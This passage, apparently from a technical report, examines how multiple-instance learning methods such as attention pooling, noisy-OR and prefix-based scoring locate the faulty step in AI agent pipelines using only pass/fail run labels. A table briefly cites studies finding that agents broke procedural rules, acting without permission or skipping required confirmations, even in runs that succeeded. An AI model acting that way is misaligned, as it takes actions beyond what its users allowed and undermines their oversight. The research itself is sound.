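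Much of this dispute comes from pathology, where the bag is a scanned tissue slide with one diagnosis and the instances are small patches of the image. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) expresses the view of people who use attention scores, that the scores help identify the patches most relevant to the diagnosis. According to *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025), attention maps do not faithfully represent how the model decides. Pathologists can outline the tumour on a slide, so researchers can measure how often high attention scores fall inside the outline.

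Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification*, explain why the weights can mislead. Sound instances may get large weights, because they are strong evidence that a bag is negative. An instance's influence also depends on the classifier that follows the pooling. If that classifier is linear, the log-odds of failure are

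b + a₁s₁ + ... + aₙsₙ

where b is a constant, aᵢ is the attention weight of output i, and sᵢ is the classifier's score for that output alone. A positive score pushes the prediction towards failure and a negative one towards success. Cai and colleagues therefore judge instances by the product of weight and score.

### When the sign of failure is a missing output

Suppose the accounts pipeline also has a checker, which it skips when the system is busy. In the log, nearly every run with the checker succeeded and nearly every run without it failed. A model can then learn b = 3, a score of −10 for the checker's report and 0 for every other output. If the report gets a weight of 0.7, the log-odds of failure are 3 − 7 = −4, a probability of 2%. Without a report, the log-odds are 3 and the probability is 95%.

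These predictions are excellent, but every step in a failed run contributes exactly 0, so the prediction of failure comes entirely from the constant. Some step will still have the largest attention weight, and anyone who treats the weights as blame will blame that step. The rule also stops working if the operator makes the checker run every time, because the model will then predict success even when the checker misses an error.

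*Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) tested whether popular models learn rules of this kind. In its basic test, each instance is a list of 16 numbers. Ordinary instances scatter around 0, and every positive bag also contains one to four positive instances, which either scatter more widely or centre on 1. Every negative training bag contains a "poison" instance with values near −10, which is very easy to detect. Two rules therefore fit the training data. One labels a bag positive if it contains a positive instance, and the other labels it positive if it contains no poison. Only the first follows the any-fault rule.

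In the test data, Raff and Holt put the poison in the positive bags instead. This doesn't affect a model that relies on finding positive instances, but it reverses the predictions of a model that relies on the poison being absent. They trained each neural network on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000.

| Model | How it predicts a bag's label | AUC in training | AUC in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
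| mi-Net | Highest instance score | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | Infers a label for each instance | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | Combines features, then classifies | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling | Weights features, then classifies | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | Transformer across instances | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GNN-MIL | Graph network across instances | 1.000 | 0.000 |

An AUC of 0 means the model ranked every negative bag above every positive one. A fifth popular design, based on Hopfield networks, failed to learn even the training data.

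Raff and Holt's test shows that a model can make near-perfect predictions using a rule that involves no faulty instance. They deliberately made the invalid signal easier to detect, so the test doesn't measure how often models learn such rules from real logs. Attackers have exploited similar weaknesses in production antivirus software by adding harmless content to malicious files. In a pipeline, a routine message such as "all checks passed" might lower the failure score in the same way.

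Passing the test is weak evidence that a model is sound. A model trained on copied bag labels also passed, with a test AUC of 0.998, although that method ignores the any-fault rule. Raff and Holt therefore recommend using their tests only to find invalid models.

Sometimes the missing checker does cause the failure. An engineer can add an entry such as "checker skipped" to the trace so that a model can score the omission as an instance.

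### Jang and Kwon's theorems

In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon (2024) offer a theoretical explanation of these results. They argue that a model cannot learn about single instances if it mixes their features before making a prediction. They conclude that, in general, only "conjunctive pooling" makes instances learnable. This method scores each instance separately, then adds up the scores, weighted by attention: P = a₁p₁ + ... + aₙpₙ. According to their theorems, taking the maximum or mean of the scores is enough only if the instances are independent.

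"Learnable" here means that, given enough data, a model's expected loss will very probably come close to the lowest that its class of models can achieve. The conclusion therefore depends on how Jang and Kwon define the loss. They compare the prediction for an instance with the label of its bag. In the accounts run, a model would incur a loss for labelling the correct plan as sound, because the run failed.

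A model can do well by this measure without finding any faults. If each run has 20 outputs, and each output is independently faulty 10% of the time, 88% of runs fail. A perfect fault detector labels 90% of the outputs as sound. Most of these are in failed runs, so its labels differ from the run's label for 78% of all outputs. A model that labels every output as faulty differs for only 12%, so it has a much lower loss, although it is wrong about 90% of the outputs.

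A model that produces probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels can still learn to rank faulty outputs above sound ones by minimising this loss, but only if every kind of sound output also occurs in successful runs. Doran and Ray identified this condition, and the theorems in Jang and Kwon do not include it.

Their proofs do not justify going from bag labels to instance labels. The proof for maximum and mean pooling replaces the loss on the bag's label with a sum of losses on the instances' own labels, without justifying why the two are equal. The theorem for conjunctive pooling cannot hold in general for true instance labels. In the earlier example of a planner that always errs and a writer that never does, a conjunctive model can give the writer's output a score of 1 and all the weight, and the planner's output a score of 0. It then predicts every outcome correctly but identifies the wrong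 component as the cause.

Conjunctive pooling also allows the missing-checker rule. Suppose the checker's report scores 0 and gets 97% of the weight whenever it is present, while every other output scores 1. The predicted failure probability is then 3% for runs with a report and 100% for runs without one. Every step in a failed run has the maximum fault score.

The experiments support conjunctive pooling better than the theorems do. Jang and Kwon made bags of ten handwritten digits and labelled them by which digits occurred together, for example "contains a 1 but no 7". They then measured how well each model classified whole bags and single digits.

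| Pooling | AUC for bags | AUC for single digits |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive (weights features, then scores each instance) | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL was the best of these four at classifying bags but little better than guessing on individual digits. Scoring each instance before applying the weights helped greatly here. However, this is one artificial dataset, and some of its labels depend on a digit being absent, which the any-fault rule excludes.

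A second experiment is relevant to pipelines because its instances are ordered. Using artificial series of web traffic, Jang and Kwon added to the model a recurrent network, which carries information from one time point to others. The model's score for ranking the relevant time points rose from 0.676 to 0.714 out of 1 when only the attention weights used this information, but fell to 0.523 when the instance scores used it. Giving the scorer more context therefore makes it less clear which step a score refers to.

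### How often attention weights find the right place

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, tested attention weights on artificial bags whose instances all had known labels. Each bag held 250 random vectors, handwritten digits or measurements of single cells from breast tumours. For each task, they chose the five model configurations that classified bags most accurately and retrained each 100 times from different random starting points.

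On the tasks that followed the any-fault rule, the weights separated positive from negative instances with an average AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. Most models gave useful weights, but between 1.3% and 6% of them, depending on the data, had an AUC of 0.65 or less. Haab and colleagues call these silent failures because the models' accuracy on bags does not reveal them. With the random vectors, every model classified the validation bags perfectly, yet for one configuration the AUC of the weights differed by 0.74 between the best and worst retraining. With the digits, the correlation between bag accuracy and the quality of the weights was −0.03.

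Silent failures were much more common when a bag was positive only if two kinds of instance occurred together. In tests of this kind with random vectors, 69% of models had poor weights. A similar problem could arise with a pipeline that fails only when errors occur in combination.

Measurements on real medical images also show a gap. *Sm* (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues, 2024) compared ten models on three datasets, training each model five times. The table gives average AUCs for four of the models on CAMELYON16 (slides for detecting the spread of breast cancer) and PANDA (prostate biopsies).

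| Model | CAMELYON16, slides | CAMELYON16, patches | PANDA, slides | PANDA, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.956 | 0.819 | 0.933 | 0.768 |
| TransMIL | 0.973 | 0.781 | 0.933 | 0.751 |
| CAMIL | 0.984 | 0.742 | 0.938 | 0.785 |
| SmAP | 0.976 | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.799 |

CAMIL had the highest slide score of all ten models on CAMELYON16, but SmAP was far better at locating tumours, so choosing between them by slide score would have meant picking the one that was worse at locating them. A model with a fair patch AUC can also label patches poorly. TransMIL's patch AUC was 0.781, but its F1 was only 0.127 when Castro-Macías and colleagues used its scores to label patches as tumour or normal.

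SmAP, the paper's own model, adds a smoothing step to attention pooling because neighbouring patches usually have the same label. This is a poor assumption for a pipeline, where a faulty retrieval can directly follow a sound one, so the improvement may not carry over.

The quality of the weights also varies between datasets. In *SGPMIL*, Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2025) measured a patch AUC of 0.910 for attention pooling on CAMELYON16, but only 0.560 on BRACS, a set of slides labelled benign, atypical or malignant. TransMIL did worse than attention pooling on CAMELYON16 (0.803) but much better on BRACS (0.852). An engineer therefore can't assume that a method that locates faults well in one pipeline will do so in another. Their own model, which estimates a probability distribution for each weight, reached 0.979 on CAMELYON16 and 0.899 on BRACS, so a model trained only on slide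 labels can still locate the relevant patches well.

*No negatives needed* (2025) describes "inverted" heatmaps, in which normal tissue sometimes gets higher attention than the tumour. In the same models, the classifier's scores for individual patches located tumours much better than the attention weights did. This fits the analysis by Cai and colleagues. An engineer who already has an attention model can try the patch scores first.

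Retraining the network that produces the embeddings adds another risk. Du, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space*, trained an image network together with attention pooling on bags of photographs from 100 classes. The model initially classified single photographs better than chance, because the network was pretrained on other images, but its accuracy fell to chance by the end of training. They attribute this to the features changing while the pooling was learning from them. With a modest number of run labels, keeping the language model's embeddings fixed is probably safer.

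### Constraining the model and checking its blame

A model cannot learn the missing-checker rule if adding an output can never lower its predicted probability of failure. This is true of models that score each output without seeing the others and then combine the scores by taking the maximum, as mi-Net does, or by noisy-OR. A network that receives the whole trace can still learn the rule by raising the scores of all the steps that did run when the checker is missing.

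The constraint hurts prediction when the any-fault rule is false. In a second test by Raff and Holt, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of instance. On this test, mi-Net's AUC fell to 0.000, while attention pooling scored 1.000. A constrained model can still attribute the failure to a symptom that occurs only in failed runs, such as the writer's apology for missing figures.

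An engineer can check an existing model for one-way behaviour by changing its inputs. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) tested three models that predict heart disease with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90. A larger ST depression, a warning sign on a heart trace, should never lower the predicted risk, but in all three models it did so in 77% to 87% of the applicable cases. For a pipeline, the engineer could insert a wrong figure into a successful run, or a harmless report into a failed one. Under the any-fault rule, neither change should lower the failure score.

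Retraining the model several times shows whether it consistently blames the same component. Haab and colleagues averaged the weights of 20 models from several configurations, and none of these ensembles had poor weights on the any-fault tasks. On the hardest two-kind task, 15% of them did. Models can also agree because they all learned the same shortcut. If the missing checker is the easiest sign of failure in the log, 20 retrained models may all rely on it.

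*ReaMIL* (2026) measures how few patches can reproduce a model's prediction, which requires no patch labels. A similar test on a failed run would show whether the model relies on the steps with the largest weights. It would not show whether those steps were faulty, since a model can rely on a symptom of the fault instead of its cause.

Researchers therefore have to compare the scores with known faults. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends validating attention maps against regions marked by experts and testing whether the maps stay stable across scanners, stains and institutions. By contrast, *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) offers its heatmaps only as qualitative evidence reviewed by pathologists, because its model was trained on slide labels.

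For a pipeline, the engineer can mark the faulty outputs in a sample of failed runs that the model has not seen, then measure how often the model's highest-scoring output is one of them. The engineer can report this hit rate separately from the model's accuracy at predicting whether a run fails, and compare it with simple baselines such as always choosing the last step. With 100 marked runs, a hit rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If nobody can tell from the trace which output was wrong, the engineer can test the highest-scoring one by replay.

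## Whether any error means failure

A model that takes the maximum of its output scores, or combines them by noisy-OR, assumes that a run fails exactly when at least one component makes an error. Real pipelines break this rule when a later step repairs an error, when a run fails although every component did its job, or when errors that are harmless alone cause a failure together.

### Errors that later steps repair

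Suppose only the retriever in the accounts pipeline makes errors. It fetches a wrong figure in 20% of runs, and a checker catches half of these errors and has the figure fetched again. Of 1,000 runs, 100 fail and 900 succeed, but in 100 of the successful runs (11%) the retriever first fetched a wrong figure. A successful run therefore no longer shows that every output in it was correct.

How much repairs distort the results depends on the method. Doran and Ray's learning rule treats every output from a successful run as sound, so if a faulty output is repaired in even one run, the rule would treat all outputs of that kind as sound. Noisy-OR is less affected. Half the runs with a forecast fail, so it would give forecasts a score of about 0.5 instead of 1, which is still well above the score for sound outputs. But repairs can change the ranking of components. If the writer errs in only 12%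 of runs but no later component can repair its errors, it causes more failures than the retriever and looks less reliable.

Several groups have measured how often successful runs contain errors. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) found that only 1.2% of simple arithmetic samples had a wrong step followed by a right answer. *ProcessBench* (2024) covers harder mathematics, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) covers physics solutions by three leading models.

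*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated runs of coding agents, and *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did the same for agents that research questions on the web. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents acting on behalf of patients, and *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for cases where agents broke procedural rules, such as by acting without permission or skipping a required confirmation.

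| Source | Successful runs | What counts as an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProcessBench* | Mathematics, easiest problem set | Wrong step | 3.5% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 physics solutions | False step | 16% |
| *BABA-Bench* | 921 patient-advocacy runs | Broken procedural rule | 28% |
| Wang and colleagues | Web research | Mistaken or unsupported judgement that affects the answer | 37% |
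| *ProcessBench* | Mathematics, Omni-MATH problems | Wrong step | 52% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 610 coding runs | Error from which the agent recovered | 71% |
| *Willful Disobedience* | 58 runs with a perfect outcome score | Broken procedural rule | 83% |

Successful runs contain errors more often in harder scenarios. In *BABA-Bench*, 11% of successful runs broke a rule in the easiest scenarios and 45% did in the hardest. The percentages also depend on what counts as an error. A skipped confirmation may never affect the outcome, so an operator who counts it as an error should expect some runs with errors to succeed.

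An agent's chance of recovering from a mistake varies by task. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. The figure was 72% in software engineering but 19% in computer use. They attribute the difference to feedback: a failing test exposes a programming error even if the agent's reasoning missed it. Because the samples were small, they describe these contrasts as directional. Failure rates also varied by type of error. In the research runs that Wang and colleagues studied, gaps in evidence were the most common fault, but runs with such gaps failed less often than runs with some rarer faults, such as missed checks.

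One response is to change which errors count. Yeh and colleagues, who developed OAT, count a step as contributing to a failure only if its error was not corrected later. This brings the labels closer to the any-fault rule but makes them harder to learn. The same forecast is labelled faulty in a run where its error reached the answer and sound in a run where the checker caught the error, so a model that scores each output alone cannot tell the two cases apart.

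### Failures without a faulty component

Suppose the company later corrects its published revenue, but the grader's reference answer still uses the old figure. If the pipeline finds the new figure and calculates correctly, the grader labels the run "failed" even though all the pipeline's outputs are sound.

Yeadon and colleagues found errors in the reference answers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely, 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Another question, on metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed ten million, although one million is an equally standard choice.

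Tests and environments can also be at fault. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a software development benchmark, distinguishes missing instructions, tests stricter than the instructions justify, missing software in the environment, and errors in grading. Zhao and colleagues attributed 8.8% of 1,184 failed coding runs to an external blocker. The share may be higher in an ordinary log, because they had already excluded 1,197 of the 5,040 planned runs for ending abnormally or never finishing, mostly because of infrastructure problems. An operator might have labelled those runs as failed.

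Under plain noisy-OR, the blame assigned to the components in each failed run adds up to at least 1, even if none of them produced a faulty output. Suppose four components each err in 1% of runs, and a broken environment or grader independently causes 5% of runs to fail. About 8.7% of runs then fail, and 55% of those failures involve no faulty component. If noisy-OR attributes all the failures equally to the four components, each one's estimated error rate is 2.3% instead of the true 1%.

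Methods that read the trace have a similar weakness. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models sound solutions along with a wrong answer that was described as known to be correct. The share of solutions that the models flagged as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model placed the supposed error at a step inside the reasoning. So if a grader mistakenly marks a correct run as a failure, a method that reads the trace can find a fault that isn't there.

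*Verifying the Verifiers* tested how well models separate task defects from agent errors, and also had people annotate 158 cases. The rate of task defects differed significantly between two benchmarks, so an engineer should not use a rate measured on another pipeline. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends differential testing, which means rerunning the same output with a controlled change to the agent, test setup or environment and checking whether it still fails. For the accounts pipeline, the engineer could give the same answer to a second, independent grader.

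### Slips that cause failure only together

Suppose the planner sometimes fails to ask for reported figures, and the retriever sometimes takes the first search result without opening it. Either a precise plan or a careful search is enough to keep a forecast out of the answer, so the pipeline fails only when both errors occur.

If each slip occurs independently in 20% of runs, both occur in 4%, and only those runs fail. Noisy-OR cannot represent this pattern. Its best fit gives each slip a score of about 0.11 and predicts that runs with both fail 20% of the time, although they always fail. The engineer sees two low scores and may not notice that the slips matter only in combination. In replay, correcting either slip prevents the failure, so an engineer who follows the convention of choosing the earliest useful correction blames the planner merely because it acts first.

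Sometimes correcting a single error is not enough to fix a failed run. If the retriever gets both years' revenue wrong, correcting one figure still leaves the percentage wrong. The any-fault rule holds here, since either error alone would cause a failure, but neither error meets the usual definition of a decisive error. *DCFA* therefore defines the decisive error in such runs as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. A yes-or-no flag cannot measure a partial reduction, so *DCFA* has a model simulate the corrected outcome and measures how close its meaning is to the right answer.

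Yeh and colleagues don't require that correcting a single step would save the run. They accept several contributing steps, because errors in complex tasks often compound and annotators usually have neither a perfect replacement action nor a way to rerun the task. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and that the failure built up gradually. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises leaving the cause unresolved when the trace isn't enough to identify one origin, and recording which observation is missing.

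### Adding a leak and a survival probability

Two extra parameters let noisy-OR allow for faultless failures and recovered errors:

P = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − s₁p₁)(1 − s₂p₂)...(1 − sₙpₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that output i is faulty. The survival probability sᵢ is the chance that an error in output i goes unrepaired and makes the run fail. The leak λ is the probability that something outside the components makes the run fail. Setting λ to 0 and every sᵢ to 1 gives plain noisy-OR.

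The table shows the results of applying both versions to the three outputs scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the earlier example, with a leak of 0.05 and a survival probability of 0.5. Each entry is the probability that an output was faulty, given the outcome.

| Score before the outcome | Run failed, plain | Run failed, extended | Run succeeded, plain | Run succeeded, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.43 |
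| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |

The main change is in the successful runs, which now only lower the suspicion instead of clearing every output.

Outcome flags cannot determine the survival probability, because it appears in the formula only multiplied by pᵢ. A retriever that errs in 20% of runs and has half its errors repaired produces the same flags as one that errs in 10% with no repairs. The product still shows how often a component's errors cause failures. But to learn how often the component errs, an engineer needs labels on individual outputs, including some from successful runs.

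The leak, which is the probability that a run fails when no component is at fault, is hard to separate from the error rate of any component that always runs. If a planner ruins 5% of runs and its bad plans look like its good ones, the data will be the same as for a perfect planner and a 5% leak. If the engineer fixes the leak too high, the model will attribute real component faults to the leak, and if it is too low, the model will attribute a broken grader's errors to sound components. Recognisable differences between good and bad plans can make it possible to tell the planner's errors from the leak.

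### Threshold and count rules

Neither parameter handles slips that cause failure only in combination. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, describe more general rules that do. In their example, a landscape photograph with sand but no water is classified as a desert, one with water but no sand as an ocean, and one with both as a beach. Similarly, the vague plan and the careless search make the run fail only when they occur together.

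A presence rule requires at least one instance of each of several kinds. A threshold rule sets a minimum number for each kind, for example two failed searches and one missing check. A count rule also sets a maximum. Raff and Holt write all three rules as functions of how many instances of each kind occur. The any-fault rule is the case with one kind and a minimum of one. Maximum counts rarely make sense for faults because they imply that another error can make a failed run succeed, though two errors occasionally cancel out.

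If a single error doesn't always cause a failure, the rule linking errors to failures is another unknown, and it changes the estimated error rates. Take four components that err independently and equally often, in a pipeline where 10% of runs fail. If one error is enough to cause a failure, each component errs in 2.6% of runs. If it takes at least two, each errs in 14.3%, and 40% of successful runs contain an error. The pass/fail labels alone fit both rules, and Sabato and Tishby's guarantees assume that the learner already knows the rule. A fully general rule for four components would need a separate failure probability for each of the 16 combinations of faults, and the log does not show which combination occurred. Raff and Holt describe building neural networks that respect these more complex rules as an open problem.

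Counting errors in annotated runs gives only limited evidence of whether failure requires a threshold number of errors. Wang and colleagues found that successful runs mostly contained one error or none, while failed runs were much more likely to contain several, sometimes five or more. A similar pattern would appear without a threshold if each error independently had a 50% chance of causing failure, because runs with one error would fail 50% of the time and runs with five would fail 97% of the time. Errors inherited from earlier ones raise the count further. Finding that runs with a single original error almost never fail would be stronger evidence for a threshold.

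### Checking the rule on a small sample

The any-fault rule is a fair approximation for short pipelines in which every output feeds into the answer, nothing checks or retries earlier work, and the grader is reliable. Simple arithmetic tasks nearly meet these conditions. Adding a checker improves a pipeline but makes the rule less accurate, because some errors are then corrected before they affect the answer. The rule is therefore a poor approximation for coding agents that run tests and fix what fails. It is also poor for long research tasks with many searches that turn out not to matter.

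An engineer can test the rule by auditing, say, 50 successful and 50 failed runs to estimate the share of successful runs that contain an error and the share of failed runs that contain none. The auditors should not know the outcomes, since people who know that a run failed may search until they find an error. They should also agree beforehand on whether to count harmless rule-breaking and corrected mistakes. It is easier to judge whether a run contains an error than to locate it. When Yeadon and colleagues compared human and AI annotations, the two agreed on whether an error was present in 79% of solutions, but when both named a step, they chose the same one in only 51% of cases.

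The audit deliberately includes many failures, so the engineer has to weight the results by the pipeline's actual failure rate. Suppose 10% of all runs fail, and the auditors find errors in 6 of the 50 successful runs and 45 of the 50 failed ones. Then 10.8% of all runs have an error but succeed, and 9% have an error and fail, so about 45% of runs with an error fail (9 / 19.8). About 1.2% of runs without an error fail, which is an estimate of the leak.

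The same calculation for the runs that Wang and colleagues annotated gives about 73% and 4%. In these runs, errors strongly predict failure, but success is far from proof that every step was sound. The annotators could see the correct answer, which may have made errors in failed runs easier to find.

A small audit gives only rough estimates. If auditors find errors in 6 of 50 successful runs, the true share of successful runs with an error could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, and the share of runs with an error that fail could be anywhere from 29% to 69%. Six cases are also too few to show how the chance of repair differs among four components. If the auditors find no errors in 50 successful runs, the true share is probably below 6%, and it is reasonable to treat successful runs as error-free. If they find many, the engineer can use a survival probability estimated from the audit to give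 success less weight as evidence that a run had no errors. If many failed runs contain no error, it is better to repair the grader or environment and relabel those runs than to account for them with a leak parameter.

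## Whether errors in different components are independent enough

Noisy-OR assumes that components err independently, so in this model a bad plan doesn't change the chance that the code tool errs. In a real pipeline, an error in one component often causes an error in the next, and the run labels may then fit several explanations of where failures begin.

Suppose the accounts pipeline fails in 100 of 1,000 runs. In 80 of those failures, the planner names a column that the accounts file doesn't have, and the code tool stops with an error message. In the other 20, the plan is right, but the code tool misspells the column name and stops with the same message.

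| Runs | Plan | Code tool's output | Outcome | Where the failure began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Wrong column | Error message | Failed | Planner |
| 20 | Right column | Error message | Failed | Code tool |
| 900 | Right column | Result | Succeeded | |

The rule "blame the code tool" predicts all 1,000 outcomes correctly, because a run fails exactly when the code tool reports an error. But the rule is wrong about the origin of 80 of the 100 failures. An engineer who follows it and fixes the misspellings will prevent 20 failures, whereas fixing the planner would prevent about 80.

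More runs of the same kind would not help, because a rule that blames the planner for wrong columns and the code tool for the remaining failures makes identical predictions. Training has the same problem. Once noisy-OR gives the error message a score of 1, it predicts failure with probability 1 whatever the plan's score. The blame assigned to the plan then equals its current score, so failed runs no longer change that score. Successful runs don't change it either, because they contain no such plans.

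Suppose that in 8 of the 80 runs with a faulty plan, the code tool silently uses another column, so the answer is wrong but there is no error message. A model can then predict those failures only by giving the faulty plan a high score. In the other 72 runs, both the plan and the error message score highly. The code tool misspells a name in about 2% of runs with a sound plan (20 of 920). If it does so equally often when the plan is faulty, those 72 failures almost certainly began with the planner. This calculation assumes that the components' own errors are independent, but their outputs can depend on one another.

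Dependence is much less of a problem for predicting outcomes, which is all that the guarantees by Sabato and Tishby cover.

### Earlier methods for related instances

In *Multi-Instance Learning by Treating Instances As Non-I.I.D. Samples*, Zhou, Sun and Li (2008) linked similar instances within each bag to form a graph, then classified bags by comparing their graphs. A faster version, miGraph, divides each instance's weight by the number of instances similar to it, including itself. Ten nearly identical retries in a trace would therefore count as roughly one step.

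On 20 text collections, miGraph classified an average of 67.9% of bags correctly, compared with 51.5% for a classifier that differed only in ignoring relations between items in a bag. The gain may have little to do with real dependence, though, because each bag was a set of newsgroup posts drawn at random, so the posts in a bag did not influence one another. On some categories of photographs, the graph methods did no better than the simpler classifier, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that wrong information about structure can be worse than none.

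They tested only the labels of whole bags. An engineer could not use their links to trace an error to its origin, because the links have no direction and connect instances that look alike. A faulty plan looks nothing like the error message it causes.

Zhang (2021), in *Non-I.I.D. Multi-Instance Learning for Predicting Instance and Bag Labels*, also tested instance labels. The model, MIVAE, represents each instance with one factor shared by the whole bag and another specific to that instance. It learns both factors by reconstructing the instances from them, but scores each instance using only the specific factor.

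On 100 images of colon tissue, MIVAE classified 92.5% of images correctly, compared with 89.5% for gated attention. The improvement was much larger for single cells, where the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.747 for MIVAE and 0.513 for gated attention. This area measures how well a model ranks rare positive instances, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Modelling what instances share can therefore help to label individual instances as well as bags.

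Labelling instances correctly doesn't show which one caused the others. MIVAE obtains the shared factor by averaging over the bag, so shuffling the steps of a run would not change the steps' scores. In the 80 runs with a faulty plan, it could at best mark both the plan and the error message. It might do worse, because an error that spreads to every later output looks like something the whole run has in common, and the shared factor could absorb it.

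*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) takes the order of steps into account. Its bags are runs of software agents in simple simulated environments. Each run has a numerical total instead of a pass-or-fail label, and the aim is to recover how much each step contributed. A recurrent network reads the steps in order, carries a memory forward and predicts a reward for each step. Training compares only the sum of these rewards with the run's total.

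In one task, the agent earns points in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key. Its position doesn't show whether it has the key, so a model needs a memory to learn the rule and cannot do so by scoring each step separately. Early and colleagues report that their models reconstructed such rewards accurately. But the researchers generated the total rewards from known reward functions, and a pass-or-fail label would give a model much less to learn from.

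Even perfectly reconstructed rewards can point to the wrong step for debugging. Suppose an agent needs a key to collect a treasure. If it forgets the key, it earns nothing when it reaches the treasure. The reward model correctly assigns the missing reward to that step, although the agent made its mistake earlier.

Early and colleagues also tried an older design that predicts the total from the network's final memory. They then calculated each step's reward as the change in the predicted total from the previous step. These rewards were often poor, probably because training had never used them. A similar problem arose when researchers applied multiple-instance learning to chains of reasoning.

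### Scoring everything up to a step

LCA (learnable credit assignment), which Jia and colleagues developed for mathematical reasoning, handles inherited errors by using prefixes as instances, where a prefix is everything up to a given step. Inherited errors therefore count as positive, and the first positive prefix ends at the step where the error began. In the example above, the prefixes ending with the plan and with the code tool's output are labelled 1 and 1 in the 80 runs, and 0 and 1 in the 20.

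The drawback is that the last prefix always has the same label as the whole run. Jia and colleagues first trained a language model with max pooling, and its ability to find errors improved and then collapsed. The model had learned to evaluate only complete solutions, so its average scores across 1,024 incorrect solutions stayed near zero until the final step and then rose sharply.

Max pooling does not penalize a model for giving a high score only to the last prefix. In the accounts run from the beginning of the report, the correct prefix scores are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, but the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 have the same maximum and therefore the same loss. Judging the complete solution is also easier, because it includes the final answer. Once the last prefix has the highest score, failed runs no longer raise the earlier scores.

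LCA replaces the maximum with softmax-weighted-sum pooling:

P = w₁p₁ + ... + wₙpₙ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Here pₜ is the predicted probability that the prefix ending at step t contains an error. Higher probabilities get larger weights, and the temperature α controls how much larger. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the result is 0.75 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.47 at 1. The result approaches the maximum, 0.8, as the temperature falls towards zero, and the mean, 0.37, as it rises.

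Every prefix now has some weight, so the model benefits from marking all the prefixes that contain the error. The table compares three sets of scores for the failed accounts run. The loss falls as the pooled value gets closer to 1.

| Prefix scores | Max pooling | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the last) | 1 | 0.974 | 0.405 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.996 | 0.803 |
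| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (all) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Marking every prefix would give the lowest loss in failed runs, but a model is kept from doing this because sound prefixes also occur in successful runs, where a high score raises the loss. However, a model gains much more from also marking the two sound prefixes at temperature 1 (from 0.803 to 1) than at 0.2. A high temperature therefore gives a stronger signal for finding where the error starts, but also a stronger incentive to place it too early.

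The same reasoning applies to the 80 runs with a faulty plan. Marking the plan raises the pooled value and incurs no penalty, because no successful run contains such a plan. The first high score then comes at the planner in those 80 runs and at the code tool in the other 20, so LCA identifies the origin correctly in all 100. It does this with the same outcome labels by adding the order of the steps and a preference for marking everything that occurs only in failed runs. If the wrong column name were harmless and just happened to precede every crash, LCA would still identify it as the origin.

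Jia and colleagues also treat the weights as constants during each training update, so that every score in a failed run rises. Without this change, the update would raise a prefix's score only if pₜ is greater than P − α, and otherwise lower it. With scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 and a temperature of 0.2, that threshold is 0.55, so the update would lower the first two scores even if those prefixes contained the error. An early wrong guess could then reinforce itself. In a direct comparison, treating the weights as constants improved the average result from 62.5 to 64.3 on the benchmark described below.

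### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Jia and colleagues proved that, at a low enough temperature, only the correct instance labels minimise the expected loss, ignoring instances that never occur. As a model's expected loss approaches this minimum, its scores approach the correct labels. The proof allows any dependence among the instances.

It does need the any-fault rule and a limit on how strongly sound instances are associated with failure. For any set of sound instances, the probability that a run fails and contains one of them must be at most M times the probability that a run succeeds and contains one. This is essentially Doran and Ray's condition, with M = 1/γ − 1. The pipeline with four independent components, where γ was 0.729, satisfies it with M = 0.37.

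For prefixes, the condition requires every sound beginning to have a reasonable chance of ending in success. Suppose the retriever always picks the forecast when a user asks about one particular company. A sound plan for that company then never leads to success. The labels don't show that the retriever caused these failures, so the model can learn to treat the plan as the error.

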